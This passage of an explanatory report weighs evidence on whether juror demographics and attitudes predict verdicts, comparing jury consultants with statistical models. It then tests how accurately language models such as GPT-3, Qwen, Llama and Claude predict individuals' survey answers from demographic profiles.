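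Hepburn's article contains a similar number that is easy to confuse with this one. Once the analysis included people's ratings of the evidence, their attitudes towards the police and punishment accounted for less than 2% of the explained variation in verdicts. That figure measures what attitudes add to the evidence ratings, not how well demographics predict verdicts.

### The strength of the evidence

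If most jurors respond to the evidence in much the same way, their backgrounds can have little influence on verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviews 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999, about two-thirds of them with mock juries, and lists the strength of the evidence among the factors with consistent effects on verdicts. It also describes the most widely adopted theory of how jurors decide, the "story" model developed in Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) and later work. In this model, jurors try to assemble the evidence into a coherent account that fits the facts and what they already know about the world. A juror's background can affect which account seems plausible, but the evidence limits the choice.

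A study of real trials by Kalven and Zeisel (1966) supports this. They asked judges in about 3,500 trials which verdict they would have given. Devine and colleagues report that judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, even though judges are hardly typical members of the public. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

Studies that compare evidence directly with jurors' characteristics also suggest that evidence matters more. Hepburn reports a study of former jurors that Saks described in 1976, in which the strength of the evidence was more than seven times as powerful as attitudes in determining verdicts, and the amount of evidence more than three times as powerful. In Hepburn's own study, the share of variance explained rose to 54% when the model included how strong people thought each side's evidence was. That figure may overstate the influence of the evidence itself,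 because people rated the evidence after giving their verdict, and some may have adjusted their ratings to justify it. Their ratings were also related to their attitudes, since a person who trusts the police, for example, will find police testimony stronger.

Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, partly avoided this problem by using the judge's opinion of the evidence. They analysed real non-capital felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington and Maricopa County, Arizona. The jury's average education, income, age and religiousness, together with its mix of sex and race, accounted for about 39% of the explained variation in convictions, while the strength and complexity of the evidence accounted for roughly 43%. For acquittals, the jury's makeup accounted for 33%, and the evidence and legal complexity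 together accounted for 44%.

Jurors' backgrounds appear to matter much more in these results than in the mock trials. However, the figures are shares of the variation the model explained, not of all the variation in verdicts. The full model used many variables but only 93 trials, and Lehmann and Smith suspect it fitted some of the noise in the acquittals. The analysis also concerns the average make-up of whole juries. For individual jurors, they had a larger sample of about 1,400 people in 169 cases, and could compare jurors who sat through the same trial. Black jurors read the evidence as more favourable to the defence than other jurors did, but only by about 0.25 to 0.35 points on a seven-point scale.

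### How well lawyers judged jurors

Lawyers could not predict jurors very well on their own, and consultants had to improve on that. In *Practicing Attorneys' Jury Selection Strategies*, Penrod (1980) studied 19 Boston lawyers who had taken part in an average of 96 jury trials each. He gave them profiles of imaginary jurors, with photographs and facts such as age, occupation, neighbourhood and political leaning. The lawyers read the transcript of a murder or rape case and rated how biased each juror would be. The profiles covered 11 characteristics, but the lawyers tended to base their judgements on just one or two.

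Cleary cites Olczak, Kaplan and Penrod (1991), who similarly found that trial lawyers did no better than undergraduates in studies of jury selection. Lawyers may learn so little from experience because they get hardly any feedback. They learn how the jury voted, but not how the people they struck would have voted, so they can keep using a bad rule of thumb for a whole career.

Hastie (1991), in *Is Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire an Effective Procedure*, reviewed the research on lawyers' accuracy and reached a similar conclusion. Lawyers disagreed substantially about which information to use and which jurors to keep, and their predictions of jurors' leanings were consistently poor. Statistical models were only slightly more accurate, and the useful predictors in these models were typically obvious ones that a lawyer might have thought of anyway. Hepburn notes that the prosecutors in the Harrisburg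 trial had no social scientists, but used their strikes against the people the defence's elaborate ratings had placed highest.

Lawyers are right about some things. Darrow's rule about wealth fits the results of Lehmann and Smith, who found that jurors with higher incomes leaned towards the prosecution and that richer juries acquitted on fewer counts. The lawyers in these trials seemed to know this, since prosecutors were more satisfied with jury selection when the jury was richer and defence lawyers when it was poorer. Defence lawyers also preferred juries with more women, which is harder to justify because women leaned slightly towards the prosecution on some questions before deliberating. However, juries with more women were, if anything, a little more lenient.

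### What six strikes can change

A worked example shows how much a consultant's accuracy affects the jury. Suppose a court calls 30 prospective jurors, half of them unfavourable to the client, and the lawyer has six strikes. Random strikes remove three unfavourable people on average. That leaves 12 among the remaining 24, so a jury of 12 drawn from them has six on average. If the consultant's ratings are right 60% of the time, the six strikes remove an average of 3.6 unfavourable people. That leaves 11.4 among the 24 and 5.7 on the jury, 0.3 fewer than with random strikes.

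Even perfect ratings would leave 4.5 unfavourable jurors, because six strikes are not enough to remove 15 people. The last column of this table gives the chance that unfavourable people form a majority of the jury, if each strike has the stated chance of being right:

| Strikes that are right | Unfavourable people struck | Unfavourable people on the jury | Chance of seven or more on the jury |
|---|---|---|---|
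| 50% (random) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 36% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 5.7 | 28% |
| 70% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 21% |
| 100% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4% |

The last column matters because first votes usually decide the outcome. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first ballot in 225 trials, and Devine and colleagues report that the verdict matched the majority on that ballot more than 90% of the time. A drop from 36% to 28% is far more impressive than a difference of 0.3 of a juror, and seems well worth paying for.

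But it assumes that unfavourable jurors always vote against the client, when most of them only lean that way. Suppose the case is close, and 60% of unfavourable jurors and 40% of favourable ones would vote against the client on the first ballot. On a jury of 12, reducing the number of unfavourable jurors from 6 to 5.7 then lowers the expected number of votes against the client from 6 to 5.94. If the evidence is so strong that nearly everyone would vote the same way, the strikes change even less.

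The other side also has strikes. If it has six and is right 60% of the time, it removes 3.6 favourable people and 2.4 unfavourable ones. Nine of each remain, and the jury is back to six unfavourable members. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that lawyers' strikes were systematically related to jurors' race, but that the two sides' strikes cancelled out and had no overall effect on the jury's make-up.

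### When a small edge is worth buying

Defenders of jury consulting mostly accept that the evidence matters more than the jurors. Giewat agrees that demographic generalisations are flimsy, but argues that explaining even 1% to 10% of the variation in verdicts could be especially valuable when the evidence is balanced. He describes an employment discrimination case from his own practice in which devout Baptists had little sympathy for a plaintiff with a strong claim because he had been unfaithful to his wife. A survey about that case might have predicted their reaction, though a general rule about Baptists would not have.

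Even in Hepburn's case, which was fairly close, background explained only 8% of the variance. Background plausibly still matters more in close cases than in others, since there is more disagreement to explain. The argument about money is stronger. Cleary notes that the telephone company MCI used the method in a 1980 lawsuit against AT&T and won $600 million. If a consultant could raise the chance of winning that much by one percentage point, the advice would be worth $6 million on average. A client with so much at stake can sensibly pay for predictions that are wrong about many individual jurors.

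Defenders can also point to cases in which punishment or race is prominent. For capital cases, Hepburn cites research by Bronson (1970) that found the strongest support for the death penalty among jurors who were white, male, Republican, richer and less educated. This shows that background is related to attitudes to punishment, but not how well it predicts a juror's vote in a given trial. The evidence on race is more direct. Devine and colleagues list demographic similarity between jury and defendant among the factors with consistent effects. But similarity doesn't always help the defendant. Cleary describes a "black sheep effect", in which jurors judge someone like themselves more harshly for behaving badly.

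The most striking results come from real trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, compared juries according to the race of the people in the pool from which lawyers chose them. A pool typically had 27 members, of whom six sat on the jury, according to Queen Mary University of London's *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more*. The study covered more than 700 felony trials, none of them capital. ABA Journal's *Juries Pulled from All-White Jury Pools Convict Black Defendants More Often* gives the conviction rates:

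| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

A Black member of the jury pool could affect the outcome without serving on the jury. The ABA Journal explains that if the prosecution used a strike to remove that person, it had one fewer to use on others who may have had similar attitudes.

These figures also show that "variance explained" is a poor measure of an effect's importance. If half of the Black defendants had faced each kind of pool, the difference between 81% and 71% would explain only about 1.4% of the variance in their verdicts, less than the 2% that critics cite as proof that demographics hardly matter. But it would mean ten more convictions for every hundred Black defendants with an all-white pool. The make-up of the pool can therefore matter a great deal to justice and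 still be almost useless for predicting the verdict in one trial or the vote of one juror.

Consultants have moved away from demographic profiles, and Cleary reports that they now rely more on attitudes and values. The American Society of Trial Consultants rejects stereotypes based on race, gender, sexual orientation or ethnicity as "invalid and improper bases" for striking jurors, and encourages lawyers to ask jurors about matters specific to the case.

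## Did asking jurors about their attitudes predict verdicts better?

Jurors can hear the same witnesses and still disagree, so differences between them must have some influence. But Ellsworth notes in *Some steps between attitudes and verdicts* that most research has found that jurors' stable attitudes and personality traits account for only a small share of the variance in verdicts. One possible reason is that researchers often asked about the wrong attitudes.

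A general attitude is a view about crime, courts or authority that could matter in almost any trial, such as how much someone trusts the police. An attitude tied to the case concerns the subject of the dispute. In a damages suit, it might be the belief that people sue too readily. Someone has to ask jurors about both kinds of attitude, because they aren't visible the way age or sex is.

### General attitudes

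*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) describes the two best-known questionnaires for criminal trials. The older Juror Bias Scale has 17 statements. Nine measure how readily a person assumes that the accused committed the crime, and eight measure how certain the person needs to be before convicting. Lecci and Myers later developed the Pretrial Juror Attitude Questionnaire (PJAQ), whose 29 statements cover six attitudes, including readiness to convict, confidence in the legal system and cynicism towards the defence. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and a higher total means a stronger leaning towards the prosecution.

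Lecci and Myers gave both questionnaires to 183 students, who then watched a videotaped armed robbery trial and gave verdicts before and after deliberating. Curley and colleagues report how much of the variance in verdicts each one explained:

| Questionnaire | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Juror Bias Scale | 11.6% | 6.1% |
| PJAQ | 21% | 15.1% |

If votes and predictions both split evenly, 21% corresponds to predicting about 73% of verdicts correctly. That is somewhat better than the top of Penrod's range for background and attitudes combined. The drop after deliberation is unsurprising, because jurors have to give way to one another to reach a unanimous verdict. Deliberation also makes the second column harder to interpret, because the members of a jury no longer vote independently.

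The six attitudes differed greatly in how well they predicted verdicts. Readiness to convict correlated at 0.39 with the verdict before deliberation, and confidence in the system at 0.34. Racial bias correlated at only 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. Curley and colleagues suggest this may be because race was not prominent in the case. If so, an attitude has little effect unless the trial makes it relevant, and attitudes tied to the case should predict better.

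*Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof* (Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson, 2013) tested 113 British adults on a burglary case. It used the same two questionnaires and a third that measures authoritarian views about the law. The PJAQ alone explained 18.2% of the variance in verdicts, and all three together explained 21.2%. The authoritarianism questionnaire was not a significant predictor.

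Lundrigan and colleagues also measured how sure participants thought they had to be to convict "beyond reasonable doubt". Those who leaned towards the prosecution tended to require less certainty, which partly explained why they convicted more often. Cambridge Network's *How verdicts are affected by pre-trial attitudes* reports that attitudes and this threshold together accounted for 37% of the variability in verdicts. However, the participants all worked for one pharmaceutical company, and asking jurors how much proof they would need is close to asking how they would vote.

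The PJAQ did less well in Scotland. In *Verdictspotting*, Curley, Murray and colleagues played recordings of two homicide cases to 128 people, most of them students. The questionnaire, the choice of case and the order of the evidence together explained only about 7% of the variance in final ratings of the accused's guilt. The model for verdicts implies that a juror with an average score would convict about 23% of the time. A juror whose score was one standard deviation closer to the prosecution would convict about 34% of the time, and so would still usually acquit.

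### Attitudes tied to the case

*Predictors of Verdict and Punitive Damages in High-Stakes Civil Litigation* (2008) supports the idea that attitudes closely related to a dispute help predict verdicts. In the study, 446 mock jurors, selected to resemble real ones, saw realistic presentations of insurance, tobacco and pharmaceutical cases that were about to go to trial. Whether they believed the country had a litigation crisis predicted their verdicts.

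In *Intimate partner rape*, Lilley, Mojtahedi and Willmott (2026) compared the two kinds of attitude directly. They gave 435 people in the UK most of the PJAQ and a 30-item questionnaire on rape myths, which are false beliefs that tend to blame the victim or excuse the attacker. The participants then watched a 22-minute reconstruction of the real trial of a man accused of raping his former partner. In a model that included both questionnaires, belief in rape myths was the only attitude that significantly predicted their verdicts.

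People who voted not guilty scored 0.89 standard deviations higher on belief in rape myths than those who voted guilty. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who voted not guilty would score higher than a randomly chosen person who voted guilty about 74% of the time. This gap is large compared with the group differences discussed earlier, but the attitude scores improved predictions of individual votes only slightly. Always guessing "guilty" would have been right for 71.0% of participants. A model given age, sex, ethnicity and education was right for 71.8%, and adding all the attitude scores raised this to 75.5%. Because most people convicted, even someone who believed many rape myths was often more likely to convict than to acquit.

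The results also suggest why a group attribute sometimes predicts a verdict. About 75% of women voted guilty, compared with 60% of men, but the difference was no longer significant in a model that included attitudes. Women accepted fewer rape myths on average, so a lawyer who chose jurors by sex would have been using sex as a rough substitute for whether they accepted those myths. Even in that model, white participants were more likely to convict than others, although only 61 participants were not white.

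Even an attitude that is relevant to a case can predict little. Narby and Cutler's questionnaire on attitudes to eyewitnesses predicted mock jurors' assessments of eyewitness testimony in only one of three studies, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*.

### Short and extended questioning

American judges often limit voir dire to a few standard questions. Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, tested whether those questions are enough. They recruited 2,041 people online for three experiments, each based on a different civil case: an insurer's bad faith, a wrongful birth and a missed diagnosis. One group answered no questions, another answered a minimal set about their legal experience and whether they considered themselves biased, and a third answered extended questions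 about specific attitudes to lawsuits, the parties and the law.

Most of the extended questions predicted both verdicts and the amount of damages, while the demographic facts and the minimal questions predicted neither. The experiments had about 680 participants each on average, so a correlation much above 0.1 between demographic facts and judgments would have been hard to miss.

### Consultants against two statistical models

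These studies show that attitudes can predict verdicts, but they don't show whether jury consultants use attitudes well. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, with 410 mock jurors recruited online. The jurors completed a questionnaire about their background, their experience of work and juries, and their attitudes to discrimination, companies and personal responsibility. They then read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and chose the plaintiff, the defence or neither. The analysis excluded anyone who chose neither.

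Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and the case materials without seeing the verdicts. Each independently classified the jurors as leaning towards the plaintiff or the defence, and the majority decided. Two statistical models used the same questionnaires. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and takes their majority prediction. The nearest-neighbours method finds the past jurors whose answers most resemble a new juror's and predicts the verdict that most of them gave. Murthy and colleagues trained both models on the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors, then tested them on the other 137.

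The consultants were right about 69.3% of these 137 jurors, the nearest-neighbours model about 79.6% and the random forest about 81.8%. These percentages need a baseline. Murthy and colleagues also report each method's precision and recall, which here mean the share of its predictions for the plaintiff that were right and the share of the plaintiff's supporters that it found. From these we can work out that 78 of the 137 jurors sided with the plaintiff, so always guessing "plaintiff" would have been right 57% of the time. The same figures give the approximate share of variance in verdicts that each set of predictions explains:

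| Method | Correct out of 137 | Accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "plaintiff" | 78 | 57% | 0% |
| Consultants' majority vote | 95 | 69.3% | 14% |
| Nearest neighbours | 109 | 79.6% | 34% |
| Random forest | 112 | 81.8% | 39% |

The consultants correctly predicted the verdicts of 17 more jurors than a constant guess would have, and the random forest correctly predicted 17 more than the consultants. The random forest's lead is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 20 percentage points. The models' results are more convincing than most earlier figures for how well attitudes predict verdicts, because Murthy and colleagues tested the models on jurors whose verdicts had not been used to train them.

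The consultants agreed with one another much more than with the jurors. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 among themselves, but the published figures imply a score of only about 0.37 between their majority vote and the actual verdicts. They seem to have shared an idea of which jurors favor plaintiffs, and it was often wrong, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

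Adding race and gender to the attitude items changed neither model's accuracy. Race and gender may still have been related to the verdict, but they added nothing useful once the models included the jurors' opinions. The two most important items in the random forest both asked for opinions about race at work. The first asked whether diversity initiatives give some groups an unfair advantage. The second, although labeled "demographic", asked whether employers should consider race when they hire and promote people.

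There are several reasons not to expect 82% in a courtroom. Murthy and colleagues say that the consultants and the models had identical information, but the models were also trained on 273 verdicts in the same case, which the consultants did not see. A lawyer would have to run a large mock trial to get such data. For the fourth most important item, jurors said which side would have a harder time convincing them in an employment discrimination case, which is close to giving their verdict. Excluding people who chose neither side probably made the task easier too. The study also covered only one case, on a subject that sharply divides Americans, and used an online sample with no deliberation.

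An improvement of this size would still be useful to a lawyer. In the earlier example with six strikes, raising the share of correct strikes from 70% to 82% would reduce the chance of an unfavourable majority from 21% to about 13%, under the same simplified assumptions.

### The consultants' own case

Consultants themselves warn lawyers not to rely on a single fact about a juror. Sicafuse, Loberg and Speckart, in *Predicting Jurors' Verdict Leanings in the Trump Era*, analysed 742 mock jurors who had judged 28 civil cases between 2016 and 2018. Democrats tended to favour the plaintiff and Republicans the defence, but more than a third of the jurors in each party favoured the other side. The published test statistic implies that party affiliation (Democrat, Republican or Independent) explained only about 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. By contrast, Kim and Zilinsky found that party identification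 predicts presidential votes very well.

Sicafuse and colleagues argue that political leaning still helps if lawyers read it alongside a juror's experiences, personality and views on the issues in the case. They describe a highly conservative accountant who wanted to award more than a billion dollars in punitive damages. In a sexual harassment case, the best predictor of a verdict for the plaintiffs was agreement that most married men cheat on their wives. Liberals and conservatives agreed with this equally often, so asking about politics would not have identified the people who believed it.

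This argument is plausible and fits the other evidence on attitudes tied to the case. But Sicafuse and colleagues work for Courtroom Sciences, a firm that sells help with jury selection, and they advise lawyers to hire a qualified consultant. They say that jurors with many of the characteristics their firm associates with plaintiffs are "almost always dangerous for the defense", but give no accuracy figure. Anecdotes about surprising jurors are also easy to find after a trial.

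Jury consultants have published little that would settle the question. Murthy and colleagues cite *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science* (Heise and Heise, 2025), which argues that consultants lack systematic benchmarks, standard training and transparent ways of validating their methods. Murthy and colleagues' own experiment is one such benchmark, but it covers only three consultants and one case.

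### What jurors conceal or do not know

Mock jurors have little reason to lie on a questionnaire, but real jurors answer in front of a judge, lawyers and strangers. For *Juror Honesty During the Voir Dire*, Seltzer, Venuti and Lopes (1991) observed jury selection in 31 criminal trials in Washington, D.C., and later interviewed 190 of the jurors. About a quarter reported in the interview a crime against themselves or a family member that they had not mentioned when asked in court. Some may have forgotten or misunderstood the question, and the interviews took place more than a year after jury selection. But jurors can hide an unpopular opinion more easily than a fact such as having been the victim of a crime.

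Who asks the questions also affects the answers. *Judge- Versus Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire* (1987) describes an experiment in which 116 people eligible for jury duty gave their opinions first in writing and then aloud to an actor playing either a judge or a lawyer. They changed their answers almost twice as much for the judge as for the lawyer. A friendlier judge did not get more candid replies. People may have tried to give the answers they thought a judge would want to hear.

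Courts may lead jurors to hide their biases. *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (The Jury Expert, 2014) argues that jurors become less willing to admit to experiences and opinions if a judge tells them at the outset that they must set these aside. Sicafuse and colleagues say that jurors are generally more candid on paper than aloud, which is one reason consultants ask courts to allow written questionnaires.

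Asking jurors about their attitudes could lose much of its advantage if some of them hide their views. If a quarter of jurors hid their views so well that a model could predict their verdicts no better than a coin toss, its overall accuracy would fall from 82% to about 74%. The loss to a lawyer might be greater, because the jurors with the strongest biases may have the most reason to hide them.

Honest jurors can also be wrong about their own biases. Salerno and colleagues found little value in asking people to identify them. They also tested judicial rehabilitation, in which a judge tries to get jurors to put their biases aside. Afterwards, people said they were less biased, but their attitudes influenced their decisions as much as before. Asking jurors what they think about lawsuits or companies, and predicting their leanings from the answers, therefore seems better than asking whether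 they can be fair.

Asking jurors about their attitudes takes time, which many courts do not allow. Jury selection can last a week in some states and 20 minutes in others, and in some courts lawyers can ask few questions or none. Murthy and colleagues tested how questionnaire length affected their models by giving them random subsets of the attitude items. With 15 items, both models were right about 80% of the time. With eight, the random forest was right 71% of the time and the nearest-neighbours model 72%, barely more than the consultants managed with the full questionnaire. Eight well-chosen questions would presumably do better than eight random ones, but a lawyer would first need evidence about which questions mattered in that case.

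## How well do language models predict one person from demographics?

A language model prompted with a person's demographics has much the same task as a jury consultant with a questionnaire. Survey archives hold both the attributes and the answers of thousands of people, so researchers can check each prediction against that person's actual answers. But many studies of silicon samples have checked only whether the averages or overall patterns match.

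### GPT-3 and American voters

The best-known early test used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues took respondents from the American National Election Studies, the surveys that Kim and Zilinsky also used, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each. Each backstory contained up to ten facts about the respondent: race, gender, age, state, church attendance, interest in politics, whether they discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, party, and position between liberal and conservative. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded which candidate GPT-3 gave the higher probability.

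| Election | Respondents who voted Republican | GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote | Individual votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3 estimated the Republican share most accurately in 2012, when it got the most individual votes wrong, and least accurately in 2020, when it got the fewest wrong. In 2012 its mistakes about Republicans and Democrats nearly cancelled out in the total, whereas in 2020 they overstated Trump's share.

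GPT-3 predicted 85% to 89% of votes correctly, while always guessing the Democrat would have been right for 52% to 60% of these respondents. But two of the ten facts it was given were party and ideology. Among strong partisans, GPT-3 was right 97% of the time in all three elections. Among independents who leaned to neither party, it was right 59%, 62% and 53% of the time, and in 2020 its agreement with them was almost exactly what chance would produce. Argyle and colleagues also removed facts from the 2016 backstories to see which ones mattered. GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, though party was more useful. The other eight facts predicted votes better together than any one of them did alone.

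In most recent elections, Kim and Zilinsky's models did slightly better than GPT-3 when given people's party, and much worse when given only demographic attributes. GPT-3's result is impressive for a model of its time because it wasn't trained on any of the survey answers, but the result is mainly about partisanship.

In another experiment, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a mock interview containing a respondent's answers to eleven questions and asked for the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers, such as church attendance and vote, was associated in the real and the simulated data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of these associations differed by only 0.026 on average between the two datasets. They did not check whether each simulated answer matched the real person's, saying they had no reason to expect a match because GPT-3 draws each answer at random from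 a distribution.

A simulation can therefore match a group's overall answers exactly and still predict its members poorly. In Leppert's survey, 59% of very religious Americans called physician-assisted death morally wrong. Suppose a model answers "wrong" for a random 59% of simulated religious people and "not wrong" for the rest. Its totals match the survey, but it agrees with the real person only 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). If it answered "wrong" for everyone, it would be right about 59% of individuals, but its total for "wrong" would be 100% instead of 59%.

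### Thirty European countries

Wang (2026) separates the two kinds of accuracy most clearly, in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Wang took 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries in a recent round of the European Social Survey and used Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to simulate their answers to 42 questions on subjects such as trust in parliament, immigration, happiness and religion. The fullest profile contained 20 facts about the respondent, including country, region, gender, age, marital status, education, work, household income, citizenship and left-right political position.

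Wang calculated two correlations. For each question, the first compares the 30 real country averages with the 30 simulated ones to measure whether the model puts countries in the right order. The second compares real and simulated answers person by person within one country, which measures whether the model can distinguish between two Finns or two Italians.

In the first comparison, the correlation between real and simulated country averages depended almost entirely on naming the respondent's country. When Qwen received only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. The country alone also produced 0.52, and the full 20-fact profile produced 0.44. To check that the model was responding to the particular country named, Wang gave every respondent a false one. On questions whose answer scales ran in the expected direction,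 this reduced the correlation to 0.34, lower than the 0.40 when the profile named no country.

The language model's correlation of 0.52 is moderately useful for ranking countries, but averaging the real results from a country's neighbours gave a median correlation of 0.55. The neighbour average was also closer than the model's estimate to the country's actual level on 41 of the 42 questions.

Within countries, the models did very badly. The median correlation between their predictions and people's answers was at most 0.028 in each of the four main conditions (two models, each with two styles of prompt). An ordinary regression on five background variables reached 0.210 on the same survey. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, a model with a correlation of 0.028 would correctly guess whether a person is above or below the national average about 51% of the time. The regression would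 be right about 57% of the time.

The regression had two advantages. Wang fitted it to respondents' real answers, which the language models were never given, and one of its five variables was left–right position, which is closer to an opinion than a demographic fact. However, the full profiles given to the language models also included left–right position, along with many facts the regression lacked.

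Asking Qwen to predict how "a person with the following background" would respond, rather than to answer as that person, made no detectable difference. Accurate country averages also did not indicate accurate individual predictions. The simulated averages for Switzerland's 42 questions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, compared with 0.75 for Israel, but the average correlation within the country was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel, the highest of the 30 countries.

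Part of the failure came from how the prompts presented the answer scales. For 39 of the 42 questions, the prompt gave a range such as 0 to 10 without stating what either end meant, whereas a human respondent hears the full question and sees a card with labels. On 13 questions the numbers ran opposite to the wording, so that a high number meant disagreement, for example, and Qwen often used the scale backwards. It ranked countries in roughly reverse order on 11 questions, including ten of these 13. The same mistake probably affected its predictions for individuals. On how people felt about their household income, the correlation within countries was −0.148, so the model picked up some real differences but reported them backwards.

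Wang tested this by labeling both ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions. The median correlation within countries rose from 0.010 to 0.079. No other change to the prompt improved individual predictions, and even with this one they were still far worse than the regression's.

Random variation also hid some of the model's predictive signal. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation among simulated people in the same country was noise that changed between runs. By a rough calculation, averaging many runs for each person would multiply the correlation by 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, raising it to roughly 0.125. A developer who asks a model for only one answer per person misses this gain, though even 0.125 is below 0.210.

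### Larger and newer models

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are small by the standards of 2026. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were much worse than those with 70 billion at predicting Americans' survey answers from facts about them. Wang's results might therefore understate what demographic prompting can do.

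A test with stronger models suggests that increasing model size only partly solves the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with a demographic lookup table. For any set of attributes, the lookup table returns the answer that real people with those attributes gave most often, using a broader group if too few people match. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on others. The first set of questions had ten on social attitudes in the United States, and the prompt gave seven attributes, including party and political views. The second had 16 on values in 63 countries, and the prompt gave only country, age group, sex, education, and urban or rural residence. The table below shows how often each method gave a person's exact answer when the prompt asked for a single answer.

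| Method | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |

Asking the models for the probability of each option, and taking the most probable as the prediction, helped a little. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the lookup table on US attitudes and reached 27.7% on values, the best language model results on the two sets. Logistic regression did better than both on US attitudes, at 62.2%.

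Counting only exact matches exaggerates the gap on values, because many of those questions have long scales, on which an answer of 8 is a complete miss if the person said 9. Measured by distance, Sonnet's single answers were on average 1.84 scale points from the person's actual answer, and the lookup table's were 1.74. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the table returns the most common answer, which isn't necessarily the guess with the smallest average error.

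Like Wang's regression, the lookup table came from real answers to the same questions, and a developer who has such answers hardly needs a simulation. Developers usually use demographic prompting because no survey exists. Chen and colleagues show that the attributes contained information about people's answers that was missing from the models' predictions, but they don't show that the models would be useless when there is no survey.

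*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much background facts about a person improve a model's predictions. Three models predicted how 500 members of a Dutch panel, which has surveyed the same households repeatedly, had answered questions in 2023. GPT-5.4 predicted the exact answer 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, and 50.7% of the time with 34 facts, including gender, age, income and household composition. With the same facts, Gemini 3 Flash reached 51.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 48.6%.

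The facts improved predictions of the group's answers more than predictions of individuals' answers. GPT-5.4 improved by 29% on the researchers' measure of distance between simulated and real answer shares, while its individual accuracy rose by three percentage points. The models were also most accurate on questions that most people answered alike, where knowing about the individual matters least. Jia and colleagues didn't include a statistical model, so we can't tell from their figures whether 34 such facts could have supported a better prediction.

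*General Decision Models* (2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which models predicted 277,500 individual survey answers from demographic profiles. A model specialised in choosing among fixed options was about as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, and much faster. However, Chen and colleagues point out that SocioBench, the benchmark used, also lacks a predictor that works without a language model. Two models can be equally accurate because both have learned which answers are popular.

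By the end of 2026, developers had released stronger models than any of these. Stronger models may well interpret answer scales more reliably and use the attributes better, but they can't distinguish between people with identical attributes.

### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including privacy, hiring by algorithm, political news and luxury goods. The 1,784 participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 all of that person's earlier answers, then asked it the new questions. They also tested a version with only 14 background facts, including party, ideology and religion, and an "empty" version with no personal information.

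Peng and colleagues measured accuracy with the closeness score described earlier. Because uninformed guesses can score well on it, they included a baseline of random answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (empty version) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 background facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
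| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins were 0.119 more accurate than random answers. The empty version, which had no information about the participants and could only answer as people in general might, was already 0.105 more accurate than random. Background facts added 0.012, and the remaining hundreds of answers added 0.002, a difference small enough to be chance. In the earlier study that collected the twins' data, the twins reached 72% accuracy, which was 88% of people's test-retest consistency, so that consistency was about 0.82. It was measured on other questions, so it is only a rough ceiling for accuracy on the new ones.

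The versions rank in the same order by correlation, but the differences between them are larger. The empty version reached 0.080 without any information about individuals, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences. The 14 background facts raised the correlation to 0.145, and the full set of answers raised it to 0.197. The extra answers therefore gave the twins some information that barely affected their accuracy.

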